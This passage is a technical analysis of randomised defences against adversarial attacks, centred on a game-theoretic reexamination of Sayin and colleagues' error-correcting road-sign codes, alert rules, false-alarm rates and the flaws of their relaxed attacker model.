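The fixed replacement may be more complicated than the classifiers it replaces. For example, if the defence adds random noise to each picture, the replacement has to compute how often the network would choose each class over all possible noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a limited number of random draws, fixed in advance, can keep the loss close to that of the randomised classifier. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

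*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a zero-sum game over a two-class classifier. The attacker and the defender each add a change of limited size to the picture at the same time. The attacker can tailor its change to the picture, but the defender must choose without seeing the picture. If the classifier's boundary is straight near every picture, the attacker's best reply to any defence is a single step along the gradient. The defender's best reply to that attack is to choose at random among the changes that protect the largest share of pictures. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but always using the same one of those changes works equally well.

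Pal and Vidal tested a version of this defence on pairs of handwritten digits. It raised an approximate measure of accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% under the single-step attack, and from 71.9% to 94.0% under a multi-step attack. The measure was lower under the single-step attack both with and without the defence, although multi-step attacks usually do more damage. This suggests that the numbers are a better guide to the straight-boundary model than to real networks.

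With three or more classes, randomising can beat every fixed classifier even if all mistakes count equally. Suppose there are three equally common inputs, each from a different class, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture but cannot make all three look alike. A fixed classifier must assign each of the three shared pictures to one class, so it can protect at most one input completely, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible classes for each shared picture with equal probability classifies every input correctly at least half the time, which reduces the risk to 1/2.

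Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several data distributions where randomising significantly reduces the lowest achievable risk. They also identify three conditions that the data must satisfy for randomising to help. This is the opposite of the finding for two classes, but it concerns the best possible classifier and does not show that training will find one.

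For coded signs, randomising the decoder does not help when the total number of errors is within the correction radius, because a fixed decoder then makes no mistakes. Randomising is more useful in the car's alert rule, which must balance missed attacks against false alarms.

### What the attacker can learn by watching

A randomised rule can also make it harder for an attacker to copy the classifier. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker who observes its decisions can efficiently learn to copy it. It also shows that if the defender switches at random between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, using one of them with probability s, the attacker's best copy is still wrong on a share Δ × min(s, 1 − s) of inputs.

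The defender wants the attacker's error to be large and its own to be small. Because both errors change linearly with s between 0 and 1/2, the best choice is either s = 0 or s = 1/2, except in a tie. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 2% and 4% and disagree on 10% of inputs. The defender should use each half the time if it gives the attacker's error more than one sixth of the total weight, and otherwise always use the better one. When Vorobeychik and Li model the attacks themselves, they find that mixing the two equally is best against targeted attacks, while using only the better classifier is typically best against indiscriminate ones. In their experiments with spam filters, the benefit of mixing shrank as the defender used more training data, because the two filters became more alike.

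Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a Stackelberg game in which people such as loan applicants adjust their applications to a published rule. The best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, since the defender may put all the probability on a single classifier. They also claim that the best randomised rule is strictly more accurate if the best fixed classifiers still make errors and two of them have no best reply in common. Their proof treats the applicants' best reply as the one that causes the most errors. That need not be true, because a qualified applicant who adjusts an application in order to be accepted makes the decision more accurate.

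Tests of randomised defences can also overstate their benefit. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines defences that use an image-generating model to clean up a picture before classifying it. It splits their measured robustness into a part that remains when the attacker and the test use the same random numbers, and a part that exists only because randomness makes successful attacks harder to find. A better attack may remove the second part, as happened to several defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018.

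Repetition can also change the value of randomness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure average error, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If an altered sign has an independent 10% chance of fooling each car that passes, there is an 88% chance that it fools at least one of the first twenty. Likewise, if each car has an independent 10% chance of reporting the sign, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty reports it.

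## The coded road-sign game and its equilibrium

Sayin and colleagues published two versions of their game, the first in January 2019 and the second in a transport engineering journal in December 2020. Both deal with attacks beyond the correction radius, including complete substitution.

### The order of moves

The defender moves first and sets the alert rule, which gives the probability π_j of raising an alert after the decoder corrects j symbol errors. The attacker, who knows these probabilities, then chooses a sign and a string of n symbols to replace that sign's codeword. Any string is allowed, including the original codeword, which leaves the sign unchanged.

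Noise then changes each symbol of that string independently with probability p_e, and all q − 1 wrong values are equally likely. If the sign carries x, and y differs from x in h positions, the car receives y with probability

(p_e/(q − 1))^h × (1 − p_e)^(n − h).

Only the number of differing positions matters here, not which positions they are. The rest of the solution relies on this.

The decoder looks for a codeword within the correction radius t of the received string. If it finds one at distance j, the car reads the corresponding sign and raises an alert with probability π_j. If it finds none, the car cannot read the sign and always calls for an investigation.

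Suppose an attacker changes three symbols of a stop sign in the seven-symbol code, leaving a string two symbols away from the codeword for "speed limit 50". If the camera makes no errors, the car corrects two errors, reads "speed limit 50", and raises an alert with probability π_2. If noise turns one of the two remaining stop-sign symbols into the speed-limit symbol, the car corrects only one error and the probability of an alert becomes π_1. Noise is far more likely to corrupt one of the five symbols that already match the speed-limit codeword. Decoding then usually fails, and the car calls for an investigation.

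A more detailed rule could set a separate alert probability for every string the car might receive. This would take about 2.1 million probabilities for the seven-symbol code, and the number grows exponentially with the code's length. A rule based on the error count needs only one probability for each count. The January version sets probabilities for one to t corrected errors, so an exact codeword never raises an alert. The later version adds a probability for zero errors.

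### What each side pays

The January version measures costs in units of one changed symbol. The attacker pays 1 for every symbol it changes, gains G if the car fails to read the true sign, and pays C if the car raises an alert. The defender also pays F for false alarms. (Sayin and colleagues write the three weights as γ with different indices.) The defender's expected cost is the sum of four terms:

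| Term | Effect on the defender's cost |
|---|---|
| Probability that the car loses the true sign | + G × probability |
| Probability of an alert on the attacked sign | − C × probability |
| Number of symbols the attacker changes | − 1 for each symbol |
| Probability of an alert on an untouched sign | + F × probability |

An unreadable sign counts in the first two terms, because the car loses the sign but also reports it. Sayin and colleagues assume that C is larger than G, so an attacker gains nothing by making a sign unreadable.

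The first term penalises all mistakes equally. The defender's penalty is the same for reading "stop" as "speed limit 50" and for reading "speed limit 50" as "speed limit 60", although the first mistake is much more dangerous.

The costs also do not include the probability that an attacker is present. Dritsoula and colleagues include that probability in their game, but here the designer has to account for it when choosing F. If attackers tamper with only one sign in a thousand, false alarms have about a thousand times as many opportunities to occur as detections, so F should be correspondingly large.

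### Why the game is zero-sum

In the January version, the players' interests are not exactly opposed, because a false alarm reduces the defender's payoff by F but gives the attacker nothing. Sayin and colleagues add the defender's false-alarm loss to the attacker's payoff, so that one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. This doesn't change the attacker's best reply. The rate of false alarms on untouched signs depends on the alert rule and the noise, and the attacker controls neither, so the added amount is the same whatever the attacker does.

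The later version defines the game as zero-sum from the start. Its attacker nominally gains from false alarms, but this doesn't change how it should attack.

The zero-sum form also solves a problem that can arise in Stackelberg games. A follower may have several equally good replies, some of which hurt the leader more than others, so the leader has to guess which one the follower will pick. In a zero-sum game, replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The defender can therefore look for the rule with the lowest worst-case cost:

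minimum over alert rules of (maximum over attacks of the defender's cost).

Sayin and colleagues let the defender move first because they want a defence that does not depend on secrecy. As in the earlier zero-sum examples, revealing the probabilities does not make the defender worse off.

A best rule always exists. For any fixed attack, the defender's cost is a linear function of the alert probabilities. The worst-case cost is the largest of finitely many such functions, so it is continuous in those probabilities. Each probability lies between 0 and 1 inclusive, and a continuous function on such a set always reaches its minimum. There may be more than one best rule.

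### How noise changes a distance

To calculate the probabilities in the cost, Sayin and colleagues define ρ(m, j) as the probability that a string that differs from a codeword in m positions will differ from it in exactly j positions after noise has acted on the string.

Noise can change the distance in two ways. In each of the m positions that differ, noise restores the codeword's symbol with probability u = p_e/(q − 1), since it must hit one particular value. In each of the n − m positions that agree, noise creates a new difference with probability p_e. If noise restores a positions and spoils b, the new distance is m − a + b. Adding up all the combinations that lead to j gives

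ρ(m, j) = Σ_a C(m, a) u^a (1 − u)^(m − a) × C(n − m, b) p_e^b (1 − p_e)^(n − m − b), with b = j − m + a,

where C(m, a) is the number of ways to choose a positions out of m. Sayin and colleagues note that ρ can be worked out exactly in this way, but for their examples they estimated it from a million simulated trials.

For the seven-symbol code with 10% noise, the formula gives these values:

| Distance before noise | Distance 0 after noise | Distance 1 after noise | Distance 2 after noise | Total within the correction radius |
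|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 37.2% | 12.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 52.9% | 35.1% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Noise easily pushes a string away from a codeword but rarely brings it closer. The total therefore drops sharply between distances 2 and 3, at the edge of the correction radius.

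If the attacker has changed m symbols, the probability that the car still reads the true sign is the sum of ρ(m, j) over all j. The probability of an alert depends on every codeword, because the noisy string may end up near any of them. The probability that the car corrects j errors is the sum of ρ(d, j) over all codewords, where d is the distance from the attacker's string to each codeword. The defender's cost therefore depends on the attacker's string only through its distances to the codewords.

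### Removing and grouping attacks

With 8^3 signs and 8^7 strings, an attacker of the seven-symbol code has 8^10 options, or about 1.07 billion. Most are pointless or equivalent to others.

Without noise, the attacker has four kinds of move. It can leave the sign alone and lose nothing. It can change one or two symbols, which loses something and gains nothing because the car corrects the errors. It can make the sign unreadable, which gains G but loses C and a further amount for the symbols changed. Or it can move the string within the correction radius of a wrong codeword. If C is at least G, only the first and last are worth considering.

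Noise makes this elimination invalid, because the car may then fail to recover the true sign after only one or two changes. In most of those cases the car finds the sign unreadable, which triggers an investigation, so the attack may still be a bad one, depending on the weights.

Another elimination works with any amount of noise. The car sees only the displayed string, so the probability of an alert is the same whichever sign carries it. For each string, the attacker should therefore choose the sign that offers the best balance between few changes and a high chance of misreading. This choice does not depend on the alert rule, so all other signs can be ruled out for that string in advance, leaving 2.1 million options, one per string.

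Sayin and colleagues then put two strings in the same group if they have the same number of codewords at each distance, since swapping one codeword for another at the same distance changes none of the costs. We call these counts the string's histogram. The attacker then only has to choose a histogram.

Coding theory shows that few different histograms are possible, where a string's histogram counts the codewords at each distance from it. *On the weight distribution of the cosets of MDS codes* (Davydov, Marcugini and Pambianco, 2021) simplifies an older formula for codes that reach the Singleton bound, such as Reed-Solomon codes. The formula calculates the whole histogram from the counts at distances up to d − 2, where d is the code's minimum distance. The seven-symbol code has d = 5, so the counts up to distance 3 determine the rest.

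We can use the formula to list every histogram that a real attacker of this code can produce. Each row adds up to 512 codewords.

| Nearest codeword | Codewords at distance 0–2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | At 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 147 | 147 | 217 |
| Distance 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 108 | 181 | 207 |
| Distance 2, first type | 1 | 1 | 21 | 89 | 198 | 202 |
| Distance 2, second type | 1 | 2 | 17 | 95 | 194 | 203 |
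| Distance 3 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 31 to 7 | 69 to 105 | 213 to 189 | 198 to 204 |
| Distance 4 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 63 | 217 | 197 |

The last row is the easiest to check. For any three positions in a string, exactly one codeword has the same symbols in those positions. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven positions. If no codeword matches the string in more than three positions, each choice gives a different codeword, so exactly 35 codewords are at distance 4 from the string.

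The row for distance 3 covers up to seven histograms, one for each possible number of codewords at that distance. If y codewords are at distance 3, each accounts for four of the 35 sets of three positions, which leaves 35 − 4y codewords at distance 4. At most seven codewords can be at distance 3, because two codewords can agree with each other in at most two positions.

The seven-symbol code therefore has at most 12 histograms. A designer could put them directly into the game and solve it exactly, without giving the attacker any fictitious options.

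Longer codes have many more. In the fifteen-symbol code, [15, 3, 13]_16, a string whose nearest codeword is six changes away can have other codewords at distance 7 and above. We must know the five counts for distances 7 to 11 before the formula gives the rest. Even strings with only two changes can take some work to classify. *Weight distributions of cosets of weight 2 of the generalized doubly extended Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) examines their histograms for a related family of codes.

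### The relaxed attacker

Sayin and colleagues avoid listing the real histograms by giving the attacker extra freedom. Their relaxed attacker first chooses the distance i to the nearest codeword. This distance is at most n − k. The encoder can put the k message symbols first in each codeword, followed by n − k redundant ones. Every possible message has a codeword, so for any string, some codeword matches it in all k message positions and can differ only in the other n − k.

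If i is within the correction radius, the triangle inequality implies that every other codeword is at least d − i away. If i is larger, the others must be at least i away. The relaxed attacker may spread the remaining codewords freely over the permitted distances, as long as it puts at least one at each distance. A real attacker has much less choice, because the code fixes where the codewords are.

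This freedom makes the problem smaller, because the probability of an alert is linear in the counts. The relaxed attacker needs only the extreme cases, which put all the spare codewords at a single distance. Any other arrangement has the same effect as choosing among the extreme cases at random.

For example, suppose the attacker displays a valid codeword of the seven-symbol code, so that i is 0. Each of the other 511 codewords is at distance 5, 6 or 7. In each of the three extreme cases, one distance has 509 codewords and the other two have one each. The real counts are 147, 147 and 217. The relaxed attacker can match them on average by choosing the three cases with probabilities of about 28.7%, 28.7% and 42.5%. It can also choose the case with 509 codewords at distance 5, which no real string can produce.

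The number of extreme cases is

(n − d + 1)(n − k + 1) + t(t + 1).

This gives 21 for the seven-symbol code and 81 for the fifteen-symbol code, which otherwise has 16^15 possible strings. The exact game for the shorter code needs at most 12 attacks, so the relaxed game is larger. The relaxation is useful when a code has too many histograms to list.

A rule that limits the relaxed attacker's damage also limits a real attacker's damage, provided the relaxed attacker can imitate every real string. But it may not be the best rule against real attackers, because it also guards against attacks that nobody can carry out and so could raise unnecessary alerts.

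The imitation argument requires every real string to have at least one codeword at every permitted distance. Sayin and colleagues assume this because codes have far more codewords than symbols. In *The Weights in MDS Codes*, Ezerman, Grassl and Solé (2009) prove that every distance from d to n occurs between codewords if the code reaches the Singleton bound and its length does not exceed its alphabet size. For both the seven-symbol and the fifteen-symbol code, this proves the part of the assumption that concerns attacks displaying a valid codeword.

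For the seven-symbol code, the assumption also holds for all other strings, since no permitted distance has a count of zero in the table of histograms. For the fifteen-symbol code, it is false for almost all strings that are six changes from their nearest codeword. The relaxed attacker always gets a wrong codeword at distance 7 from such a string. A real string has one only if a codeword at distance 13 from the true codeword matches all six altered symbols. There are 1,575 codewords at distance 13, and for each one, six of the 13 differing symbols can be chosen in 1,716 ways, which gives about 2.7 million strings. The attacker can make six changes in about 57 billion ways, so at most one string in 21,000 has such a codeword.

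The relaxed attacker therefore cannot imitate these strings exactly, and the guarantee does not follow from the argument as Sayin and colleagues give it. The mistake probably makes the defence too cautious rather than too weak. Noisy readings can be decoded as a nearby wrong codeword, and a string that the car can read does not trigger the automatic investigation, so giving the relaxed attacker such a codeword should usually help it. Proving this would require checking that no alert rule reverses the effect.

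### The linear program

When the list of attacks is short, the defender can find its best rule by linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints.

Sayin and colleagues first rewrite the alert rule as a mixed strategy. Under a fixed rule, the car either always or never raises an alert after correcting a given number of errors. With t = 2, the January version has four such rules: never alert, alert only after one error, alert only after two, and alert after either. Choosing among these four at random can produce any pair of probabilities π_1 and π_2. The game becomes a table with four rows for the defender and 21 columns for the relaxed attacker, and each entry is the defender's expected cost. For the fifteen-symbol code, which corrects up to six errors, the table has 64 rows and 81 columns.

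The linear program finds the smallest number v such that some mixture of rows has an expected cost of at most v in every column. This v is the worst-case cost, and the mixture gives the alert probabilities. Sayin and colleagues use an equivalent standard form. They add a constant to all entries to make them positive, maximise the sum of a set of non-negative variables, and rescale those variables to sum to one. Adding the constant does not change the best mixture.

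The number of rows doubles with each extra correctable error, so a code that corrects 16 errors, like Voyager's, would need 65,536 rows. The program can avoid this growth by using the probabilities π_1 to π_t as unknowns, because each attack's payoff is linear in them. It then has only t + 1 unknowns, the t probabilities and v, or 17 for a code like Voyager's.

### Substitution and false alarms

We, not Sayin and colleagues, derived two consequences from the model. The first is that alerts cannot be used to tell a substitution attack from an untouched sign.

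Substituted and untouched signs both carry valid codewords. In a linear code, every codeword has the same number of other codewords at each distance, and the noise affects all codewords alike. The probabilities of correcting zero, one or two errors, and of failing to decode, are therefore the same for both kinds of sign. An alert rule that uses only these outcomes will flag substituted signs as often as untouched ones, for example in 5% of readings.

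The result is exact if the authority uses every codeword. It holds for any alert probabilities, including the one the later version adds for zero corrected errors, so that addition does not help. A longer code makes no difference either.

Sayin and colleagues suggest that cars could work together to detect tampering, since many cars pass the same sign. This would help detect partly altered signs. If every car had to correct the same two symbols, random camera noise would be an unlikely cause, though permanent dirt could cause the same pattern. But comparing error counts would not reveal a substitution, because each car would see a normal number of errors in varying positions. The cars would need other information, such as a map or the visible face of the sign.

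The equality also shows when an alert rule can reduce the defender's cost at all. Let A be the probability of an alert on an untouched sign, including investigations of unreadable ones. A substitution that changes d symbols costs the defender

G × (probability that the car loses the true sign) − d + (F − C) × A.

The alert rule affects only the last part. If F is larger than C, every additional alert makes the defender worse off against substitution and helps only by discouraging other attacks. If F equals C, the last part is zero, so the alert rule makes no difference against substitution. Several rules may then be equally good, and the linear program will return only one of them.

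If F is smaller than C, the best strategy in the model is to raise as many alerts as possible, even when the attacker leaves the sign alone. This is because the cost function treats an untouched sign as an attack with zero changes, so an alert on it receives both the false-alarm penalty F and the detection reward C. A designer can avoid this by making F larger than C or by not counting alerts on untouched signs as detections.

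### Distance as a price

The second consequence concerns when it pays to attack. We begin with the case without noise, using the January version and the seven-symbol code. The attacker's net gain depends on how many symbols it changes:

| Attack | Symbols changed | Errors the car corrects | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sign alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop two symbols short of a wrong codeword | 3 | 2 | G − 3 − C × π_2 |
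| Stop one symbol short of a wrong codeword | 4 | 1 | G − 4 − C × π_1 |
| Substitute the wrong codeword completely | 5 | 0 | G − 5 |

If the car never raised alerts, the attacker would change three symbols and let the decoder complete the last two, and the attack would be worthwhile whenever G was larger than 3. Alerts can remove this advantage. Stopping one symbol short saves the attacker one change, so it is no better than a full substitution if C × π_1 is at least 1. Stopping two symbols short saves two changes, so C × π_2 must be at least 2. In general, the car needs an alert probability of at least j/C after correcting j errors. If being caught is as bad for the attacker as changing ten symbols, alert probabilities of 10% after one corrected error and 20% after two are enough.

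This is similar to the threshold probabilities of Dritsoula and colleagues, each of which is also a step in the attacker's reward divided by the penalty for being detected. Here the reward rises by one with each symbol that the attacker can leave unchanged.

With these alerts in place, an attack is worthwhile only if G is larger than 5. The alerts raise the number of symbols an attacker must change to succeed from d − t to d, or from 7 to 13 for the fifteen-symbol code. This cancels the advantage that error correction gives an attacker, while still letting the car read dirty signs. No alert rule of this kind can raise the number above d, because a full substitution leaves no errors for the car to count.

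The result is nearly the same with noise. The attacker compares a substitution with leaving the sign alone. Both options lead to alerts with the same probability, so the cost of alerts cancels out of the comparison, whatever the values of C and π. Let R(m) be the probability that the car still reads the true sign when the attacker has changed m symbols. Substitution pays when

G × (R(0) − R(d)) > d.

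R(0) is less than 1 because noise alone sometimes makes the car lose the sign, which benefits the attacker with no effort on their part. R(d) is close to zero. For the seven-symbol code, substitution is worthwhile for the attacker if G is above 5.00 at 1% noise and above 5.13 at 10% noise. Noise makes substitution slightly less attractive, but the threshold stays close to d.

In the model, any wrong sign will do for the attacker, who therefore chooses one of the nearest codewords. An attacker who wants a specific mistake may have to change more symbols. If the designer has put "stop" and a particular speed limit seven symbols apart, replacing one with the other means changing seven symbols, instead of the five needed to reach a nearest codeword.

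The cancellation depends on how the model treats an attacker who does nothing. Such an attacker still pays C whenever an untouched sign triggers an alert. In reality, someone who stays at home has nothing to fear from a false alarm. If we remove this cost, substitution pays only when

G × (1 − R(d)) > d + C × A.

We also leave out the gain the idle attacker would get from noise. Alerts now deter substitution to some extent, because the attacker risks an investigation it would otherwise have avoided. But the deterrent is proportional to A, the rate of alerts on untouched signs, so the authority can strengthen it only by investigating more untouched signs.

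The estimate of the attacker's effort also assumes that every symbol is equally hard to change. This is plausible for someone who alters a sign by hand with small patches of infrared paint, but not for someone who prints a complete false pattern and sticks it over the old one. For that attacker, a larger minimum distance adds almost no work, and full substitution is the natural choice.

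## What the numerical examples of the road-sign game show

Both versions of the road-sign game end with numerical examples. Sayin and colleagues choose a code, a symbol error rate p_e and a weight for each kind of cost, then solve the linear program for the best alert rule. The January version covers two Reed-Solomon codes, and the later version covers six, with error rates from 1% to 20%. The error rates are assumed rather than measured, because the examples involve no cameras or real signs.

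### How often noise alone defeats the reader

The simplest results are the failure rates, meaning how often noise makes the car lose the true sign when nobody has attacked it. For the seven-symbol code [7, 3, 5]_8 at 10% noise, Sayin and colleagues report a rate of 0.0257. This is the probability that at least three of seven symbols go wrong, and it needs no simulation because the binomial formula gives it exactly. We used that formula for three of the codes discussed so far:

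| Code | 1% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| [7, 5, 3]_8 | 0.2% | 15.0% | 42.3% |
| [7, 3, 5]_8 | 0.003% | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| [15, 3, 13]_16 | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.8% |

These figures depend only on the noise model, not on the game or its weights. They show that the longer code can stay reliable under noise that would make a seven-symbol sign unreliable, if the camera reads the smaller symbols as well as the larger ones.

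Sayin and colleagues estimate the noise probabilities from a million simulated trials, which is enough for common events but not for rare ones. For example, at 10% noise, a string five symbols from a codeword of [7, 3, 5]_8 comes within the correction radius about 23 times in a million, so the simulated estimate will typically be off by a fifth. The relaxed game then multiplies such estimates, and their errors, by hundreds or thousands of codewords.

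### The alert rules in the January version

For the seven-symbol code, the January version sets the attacker's gain from a lost sign (G), the attacker's penalty for an alert (C) and the defender's penalty for a false alarm (F) all to 10. Each changed symbol lowers the attacker's payoff by 1. For the fifteen-symbol code, all three weights are 20. Sayin and colleagues publish the resulting alert probabilities but not how often the rules would flag an untouched sign. We calculated those rates, counting investigations of unreadable signs as alerts.

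| Code and noise | Alert probability after 1, 2, ... corrected errors | Untouched signs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| [7, 3, 5]_8, 1% | 68.6%, 86.1% | 4.7% |
| [7, 3, 5]_8, 10% | 13.2%, 100% | 19.9% |
| [15, 3, 13]_16, 10% | 15.2%, 17.9%, 24.8%, 50.9%, 89.8%, 99.5% | 16.5% |
| [15, 3, 13]_16, 20% | 22.4%, 16.5%, 16.1%, 22.8%, 95.5%, 99.7% | 31.0% |

In the second row, noise causes exactly one error in 37.2% of readings, and the car flags 13.2% of those, or 4.9% of all readings. It flags all of the 12.4% of readings with two errors and nearly all of the 2.6% with three or more. The total is 19.9%, so the car would report about one untouched sign in five.

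Sayin and colleagues find that the best attack in all four cases is to replace the codeword with one of the nearest valid ones. This agrees with the deterrence condition from the previous section. For the seven-symbol code, the attacker makes five changes at a cost of 5 and gains almost 10. For the longer code, the attacker makes 13 changes at a cost of 13 and gains almost 20.

A substituted sign triggers alerts exactly as often as an untouched one, so a car with the seven-symbol code would accept the false sign without an alert in about 95% of readings at 1% noise and 80% at 10% noise.

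The false-alarm rates are also much higher than they need to be. Because C and F are equal in these examples, many alert rules have the same worst-case cost, and the linear program does not minimise false alarms among them. This may explain why the last rule in the table is more likely to raise an alert after one corrected error than after three.

For the seven-symbol code, we can find the rule with the fewest false alarms by checking the 12 kinds of string that a real attacker can produce. At 10% noise, the car never needs to raise an alert after correcting one error, and needs to do so 10.2% of the time after correcting two. This rule flags 3.5% of untouched signs, most of which are unreadable anyway, while the published rule flags 19.9%. At 1% noise, the car should always raise an alert after correcting two errors and 5% of the time after correcting one, which flags 0.5% of untouched signs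 instead of 4.7%. At both noise levels, the defender's worst-case loss is 5.00, the same as with the published rule.

Alerts help the defender in these examples. If the car accepted every sign it could read, the attacker would alter signs only partly, and the defender's worst-case loss would be 6.55 at 1% noise and 5.24 at 10%. Alerts help less when there is more noise because partly altered signs often become unreadable, and the car investigates unreadable signs regardless of its alert rule.

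### The costs in the later version

The later version compares the defender's loss with and without detection, where "without detection" means the car accepts every sign it can read. Its weights differ from those in the January version. The attacker gains 100 if the car reads a sign without raising an alert and another 100 if the car fails to recover the true sign, and loses 100 for each symbol it changes. Rewarding the attacker for avoiding an alert has the same effect as penalising it for causing one, except that it raises the defender's loss by 100 in every case. The published results for [7, 3, 5]_8 also imply that a false alarm adds 512 to the defender's loss, which is the number of signs in the code.

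To check the results for this code at 10% noise, we solved the relaxed game again with exact probabilities instead of simulated ones:

| Quantity | Sayin and colleagues | Our calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from noise alone | 0.0257 | 0.0257 |
| False alarms on readable signs | 0.1082 | 0.1075 |
| Relaxed attacker, no alerts | 1,306 | 1,314 |
| Relaxed attacker, best alert rule | 145 | 145 |

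We would expect such small differences from a million random trials, so the linear program appears to have been solved correctly. A real attacker could never cause a cost of 1,306, so the table does not show that detection reduces the defender's cost by a factor of nine, though it seems to.

Sayin and colleagues report costs as high as 1,628,300, but under the cost formula, the cost cannot exceed 200 for any attack on any code. Without alerts, the defender loses at most 100 because the sign goes unreported and at most 100 because the car misreads it, and changing symbols only lowers the total.

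### How the relaxed attacker exceeds 100%

The costs are too high because the relaxed attacker can choose how many codewords lie at each distance from its string. It reaches 1,306 by choosing a string that is two symbols from one codeword and three symbols from 507 others. Noise has a 2.79% chance of bringing a string within the correction radius of a codeword three symbols away. Adding this up over 507 codewords gives 1,414%. The nearest codeword adds another 60%, so the car's calculated chance of reading some sign is 1,474%.

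With a weight of 100, that adds 1,474 to the attacker's payoff. Changing two symbols subtracts 200, and the attacker gains 40 because the car fails to recover the true sign 40% of the time. The total is 1,314, or 1,306 with the simulated probabilities.

No real string can produce such a total. The car decodes each reading as at most one sign, so the probabilities of reading the various signs add up to at most 100%. The relaxation does not impose this limit.

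It also ignores the geometry of the code. A relaxed attacker who stays outside the correction radius of every codeword is allowed to be exactly three symbols from 508 codewords at once, but a counting argument proves that a real string can be at that distance from at most seven.

A codeword three symbols from the string agrees with it in a set of four positions. Two different codewords agree with each other in at most two positions, so any two of these sets share at most two positions. Each set that contains position 1 has three more positions, chosen from the other six, and any two of these groups of three share at most one position. Each of the six positions belongs to at most two groups, because groups that share it can't share another position, and each needs two of the remaining five. Since each group has three positions, there are at most 6 × 2/3 = 4 groups. The same argument applies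 to every position, so each of the seven belongs to at most four of the original sets. Each set has four positions, so there are at most 7 × 4/4 = 7 sets.

The cost of 1,306 is calculated for a string two symbols from one codeword and three symbols from 507 others, but a real string two symbols from one codeword can be three symbols from only one or two others.

The error grows with the number of signs. For [15, 5, 11]_16, which has just over a million codewords, the same calculation at 10% noise gives a cost of about 1.62 million. The relaxed attacker puts nearly all of those codewords one symbol outside the correction radius, and each adds about 1.5% to the probability that the car reads some sign.

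Sayin and colleagues mention in the January version that further conditions on the attacker would tighten the approximation but might enlarge the problem. One such condition, limiting the total probability of reading a sign to 100%, would by itself bring every cost in the no-alert comparison down to 200 or less.

### Alerts against a real attacker

Without the relaxation, the comparison between detection and no detection reverses. The next table shows what a real attacker can achieve against [7, 3, 5]_8 at 10% noise if the car never raises an alert on a readable sign. The entries are the defender's costs, each rounded separately.

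| Attack | No alert | True sign lost | Symbols changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sign alone | 97.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 100.3 |
| Change one symbol | 90.3 | 11.3 | −100 | 1.6 |
| Change three, two short of a wrong codeword | 67.3 | 97.2 | −300 | −135.5 |
| Substitute the nearest wrong codeword | 97.8 | 100.0 | −500 | −302.2 |

The attacker does best by leaving the sign alone, with or without the published alert rule. The defender's cost is about 100 without the rule and 145 with it. Each percentage point of untouched signs that the car flags adds 5.12 to the cost in false alarms. These flags also count as detections in the model, but that subtracts only 1.00. The rule flags 10.82% of untouched signs, which adds about 45 to the cost.

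In this example, detection makes the defender worse off. The computed rule protects against a string that no attacker can make, and as a result it raises false alarms on one in nine readable signs.

The same holds for any code with these weights, as long as the penalty for a false alarm is more than 100. Changing even one symbol reduces the attacker's payoff by 100, which is the most it could gain from a successful deception. No attack can be better than doing nothing, so alerts have nothing to deter.

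This also casts doubt on how Sayin and colleagues interpret the attacker's behaviour. They call the attack at equilibrium aggressive because the attacker mostly displays a valid codeword, which they take to mean a complete substitution. In our solution of the relaxed game, the attacker displays a valid codeword about 96% of the time and the impossible string otherwise. But an untouched sign also displays a valid codeword. Substituting another would bring the attacker a penalty of 500 for a gain of 100, while leaving the original in place brings no penalty, so at these weights an attacker who displays a valid codeword is leaving the sign untouched. Their interpretation is correct for the January examples, where the penalty for changing a symbol is only a tenth or a twentieth of the gain from a deception.

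A designer could still get a meaningful alert rule from the same linear program by replacing the relaxed attacker with the real kinds of string, or by limiting the probabilities to 100%. The published cost of 145 is also a valid upper bound for the seven-symbol code, but the drop from 1,306 to 145 does not measure how much detection helps.

In these examples, the weights matter more than the choice of code. Changing from the January weights to the later ones is enough to make alerts harmful instead of useful. Sayin and colleagues do not derive the weights from data about accidents, repair crews or attackers, so an authority would need to estimate them before using the game to set an alert rule.

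### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of a few per cent is a serious problem when almost all signs are genuine. Stefan Axelsson analysed this problem for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the hypothetical example of a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, of which two are real intrusions. If the detector catches both intrusions but also flags one harmless event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

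The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If a share b of signs is altered, the car flags altered signs with probability D and untouched ones with probability A, then

share of alerts that are real = b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × A).

Suppose one reading in 1,000 is of an altered sign, and the car flags every altered sign. The January rule also flags 4.7% of untouched signs, so 2.1% of alerts would be for altered signs. The later rule flags 10.8% of untouched signs, which would lower that share to 0.9%. Substituted signs are flagged at the same rate as untouched ones, so for them the share is 0.1%, the same as their share of all readings.

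Axelsson expects people to start ignoring a detector well before its alarms become this unreliable. He also mentions old advice to burglars to defeat a building's alarm system during working hours, because the staff are used to false alarms then.

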